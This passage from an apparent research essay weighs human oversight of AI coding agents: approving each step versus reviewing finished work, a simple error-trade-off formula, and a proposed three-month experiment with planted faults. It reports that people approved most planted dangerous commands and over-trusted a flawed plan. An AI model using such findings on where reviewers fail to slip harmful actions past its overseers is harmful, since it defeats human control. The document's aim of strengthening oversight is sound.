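The percentages are the share of tasks with a correct result. Editing helped with the flawed currency plan, and approving steps helped with the badly chosen itinerary. Approving steps didn't help with the currency task because the missing transaction never came up for approval. Across all six tasks, the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

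The alarm task went worse when people could edit the plan, because the plan was correct to begin with and some people introduced mistakes. The same happened, to a smaller extent, with the other two plans that started out correct. Involving a person was therefore also a new source of errors here, whereas human-factors discussions tend to treat it as protection that may be weak.

Involvement didn't make people's trust more accurate, either. Between 80% and 89% of those who could only accept the currency plan trusted it to give the right result, but it never did. Most people who could edit the plan didn't fix it. He et al. suggest that a plausible plan is persuasive in itself. That is worrying for plan approval in coding agents, whose plans read even better.

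People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and those involved at both stages took so long that the researchers paid them for ten extra minutes in a study planned for 30. Their ratings of how well they understood the agent didn't differ significantly from those of people who had only watched.

These results suggest a simple condition that the earlier decision rule left out. Let w be the share of tasks the agent would get wrong alone, r the share of those that a person puts right, and s the share of correct tasks that a person spoils. Involvement reduces errors only when:

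w × r > (1 − w) × s

In the currency task, people involved at both stages corrected 13% of the failures. In the alarm task, they spoiled about 14% of the results that would have been right. At those rates, involvement reduces errors only if the agent is wrong at least about half the time. If the alarm task is replaced by the trip and flight-booking tasks, where success fell from 98% to 90%, the threshold is about a third. These figures come from a few tasks and are only an illustration. But when an agent is usually right, a person has more chances to spoil a good result than to fix a bad one.

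Developers should do better than this at both, because they know their own program, can run it, and mostly accept or reject a change instead of rewriting it. If an agent is wrong in 5% of changes and a reviewer repairs 60% of those, review reduces errors as long as the reviewer spoils no more than about 3% of the correct changes. A reviewer who often insists on unnecessary changes could spoil more than that.

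### What carries over to code

In the classic experiments, people had seconds to understand a problem and respond before a box reached its deadline or an aircraft stalled. Code in a working copy does nothing until someone runs it, so a developer who has lost track can stop, reread the changes and run the tests. For most software work, the first consequence of being out of the loop is therefore lost time. If the agent's connection fails halfway through the library upgrade, the developer may need an hour to work out which of the forty files the agent had finished, but no customer is harmed in the meantime.

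Software edits can be tested and undone, which favours checking the finished work over approving it along the way. A reviewer can run a finished leap-year fix on a year of old invoices and compare the totals, but at an approval prompt there is nothing to run yet. The reviewer can also see the whole change, including how one edit affects another, and can use Git to restore the earlier version if the change is bad. The human-factors tasks offered nothing like this, so the warnings about high levels of automation based on them are probably too strong for ordinary edits.

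They may be too weak in another respect. An operator could watch the boxes move, but an agent can produce more than anyone can follow. One student in the experiment by Chen and colleagues complained of getting ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. Assuming a reading speed of 500 lines an hour, reading them would take more than 20 hours, for a task that was meant to take 40 minutes. A developer who approves such a change step by step is formally still at level 5, but may know less about the program than a level 7 user who reads a short, well-tested change afterwards.

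The speed also makes approval less effective at catching wrong commands. Consistent with this, Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, and more than 80% of people trusted a currency plan that couldn't work. Both findings concern whether people notice that the automation is wrong, the outcome that the classic experiments measured least.

Checking afterwards doesn't help with migrating the live customer records, which is more like the old tasks. The case for requiring approval first depends there on whether the developer can judge that one command, not on whether approving it keeps them aware of the rest of the work.

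The laboratory findings on recovery are the hardest to apply to software agents. In the laboratory, the automation usually broke down completely and people went back to doing everything by hand, whereas a developer whose agent fails can restart it, try a different model or ask a colleague. The comparison holds only when no agent can find the fault and the developer has to know the program. Kaber and Endsley's results suggest that people who do some of the work themselves are better prepared for this. A team might have developers write some changes to the billing rules by hand, as practice, even if the agent would be faster. Nobody has shown that this works for code, and it would certainly take extra time.

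Losing skill is a separate problem from losing track of a situation, because skill fades over months. The box experiment lasted 40 minutes per student and the coding experiment lasted 90 minutes, which was long enough to detect people losing track but too short to detect them forgetting how to program.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would give the same tasks to developers at different levels, with one agent and one set of tools throughout. Suppose 150 professional developers work on copies of a billing program that they have had a few weeks to learn. Chance decides who works at which level for the next three months:

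| Group | What the agent does | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Shows a fix, with its reasons | Writes the change |
| Approve | Prepares each edit and command | Approves or refuses each one |
| Delegate | Makes the whole change and reports | Reviews the finished change |

Each developer would stay in one group, because someone who switched could carry understanding from one level to the next. The agent would be able to read the same files and run the same tests in all three groups, which would avoid the main weakness of the comparison between Copilot and OpenHands.

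Every group would also get the same number of hours. Delegating saves time during the work, and a team could spend that time on tests or a slower final review. It is more useful to compare approval with whatever else the developer could have done in the time it takes, because comparing it with no check at all would make it look better than it is.

The researchers would insert a mistake into one in 20 of the agent's changes. Some mistakes would be wrong code that passes the tests, some a command aimed at the wrong database, and some a sensible change that solves a problem the developer didn't have. Each mistake has to appear in all three groups, as a suggestion in one, a request in another and a finished edit in the third. Mistakes should be rare, because people who meet one every few minutes will look harder than they do at work. The researchers would also use the other 19 changes to measure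 how often developers spoil something that was right.

If developers catch 60% of the faults at one level of automation and 40% at another, about 100 faults per group are enough to detect the difference reliably. With 50 developers in a group, each would get 40 changes containing two planted faults, for a total of 2,000 changes per group. That is large for a laboratory study but small for a big software company. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 50% versus 40%, would take about 400 faults per group.

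To measure defects after merging, the researchers would have the developers merge their changes into a sealed copy that no customer uses. They would then run a simulated year of billing through it, including a 29 February, and trace every wrong invoice back to the change that caused it. Reviewers who don't know which group produced each change would check the code for problems that a simulation can't reveal, such as three diverging copies of the same rule. Counting only reverted changes would miss many of these defects.

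To measure recovery, the researchers would break each program in the same way at the end of the three months and time the repair. Half of each group would work without the agent, to test the loss of help that the classic experiments studied. The other half would keep the agent, but its first diagnosis would be wrong, which is a problem developers are more likely to face. A short quiz before the repair, on how the program calculates a bill, would show whether understanding explains any difference in repair times.

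Developers might behave differently in a sealed copy, because they would have no fear of doing real damage and would know that someone was studying them. A company could partly check for this by assigning levels at random in its own low-risk work, without planted faults, and following the changes for a year. That would also show what happens when people are tired, busy or attached to their own code.

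By the time such a study finished, its agent would be out of date. The results could stay useful for longer if the researchers reported separately how often the agent was wrong, how often people corrected its mistakes and how often they introduced errors into its correct work. A team with a better agent could then use its own agent's error rate to estimate how many errors would remain, although people may become less attentive when the agent makes fewer mistakes.
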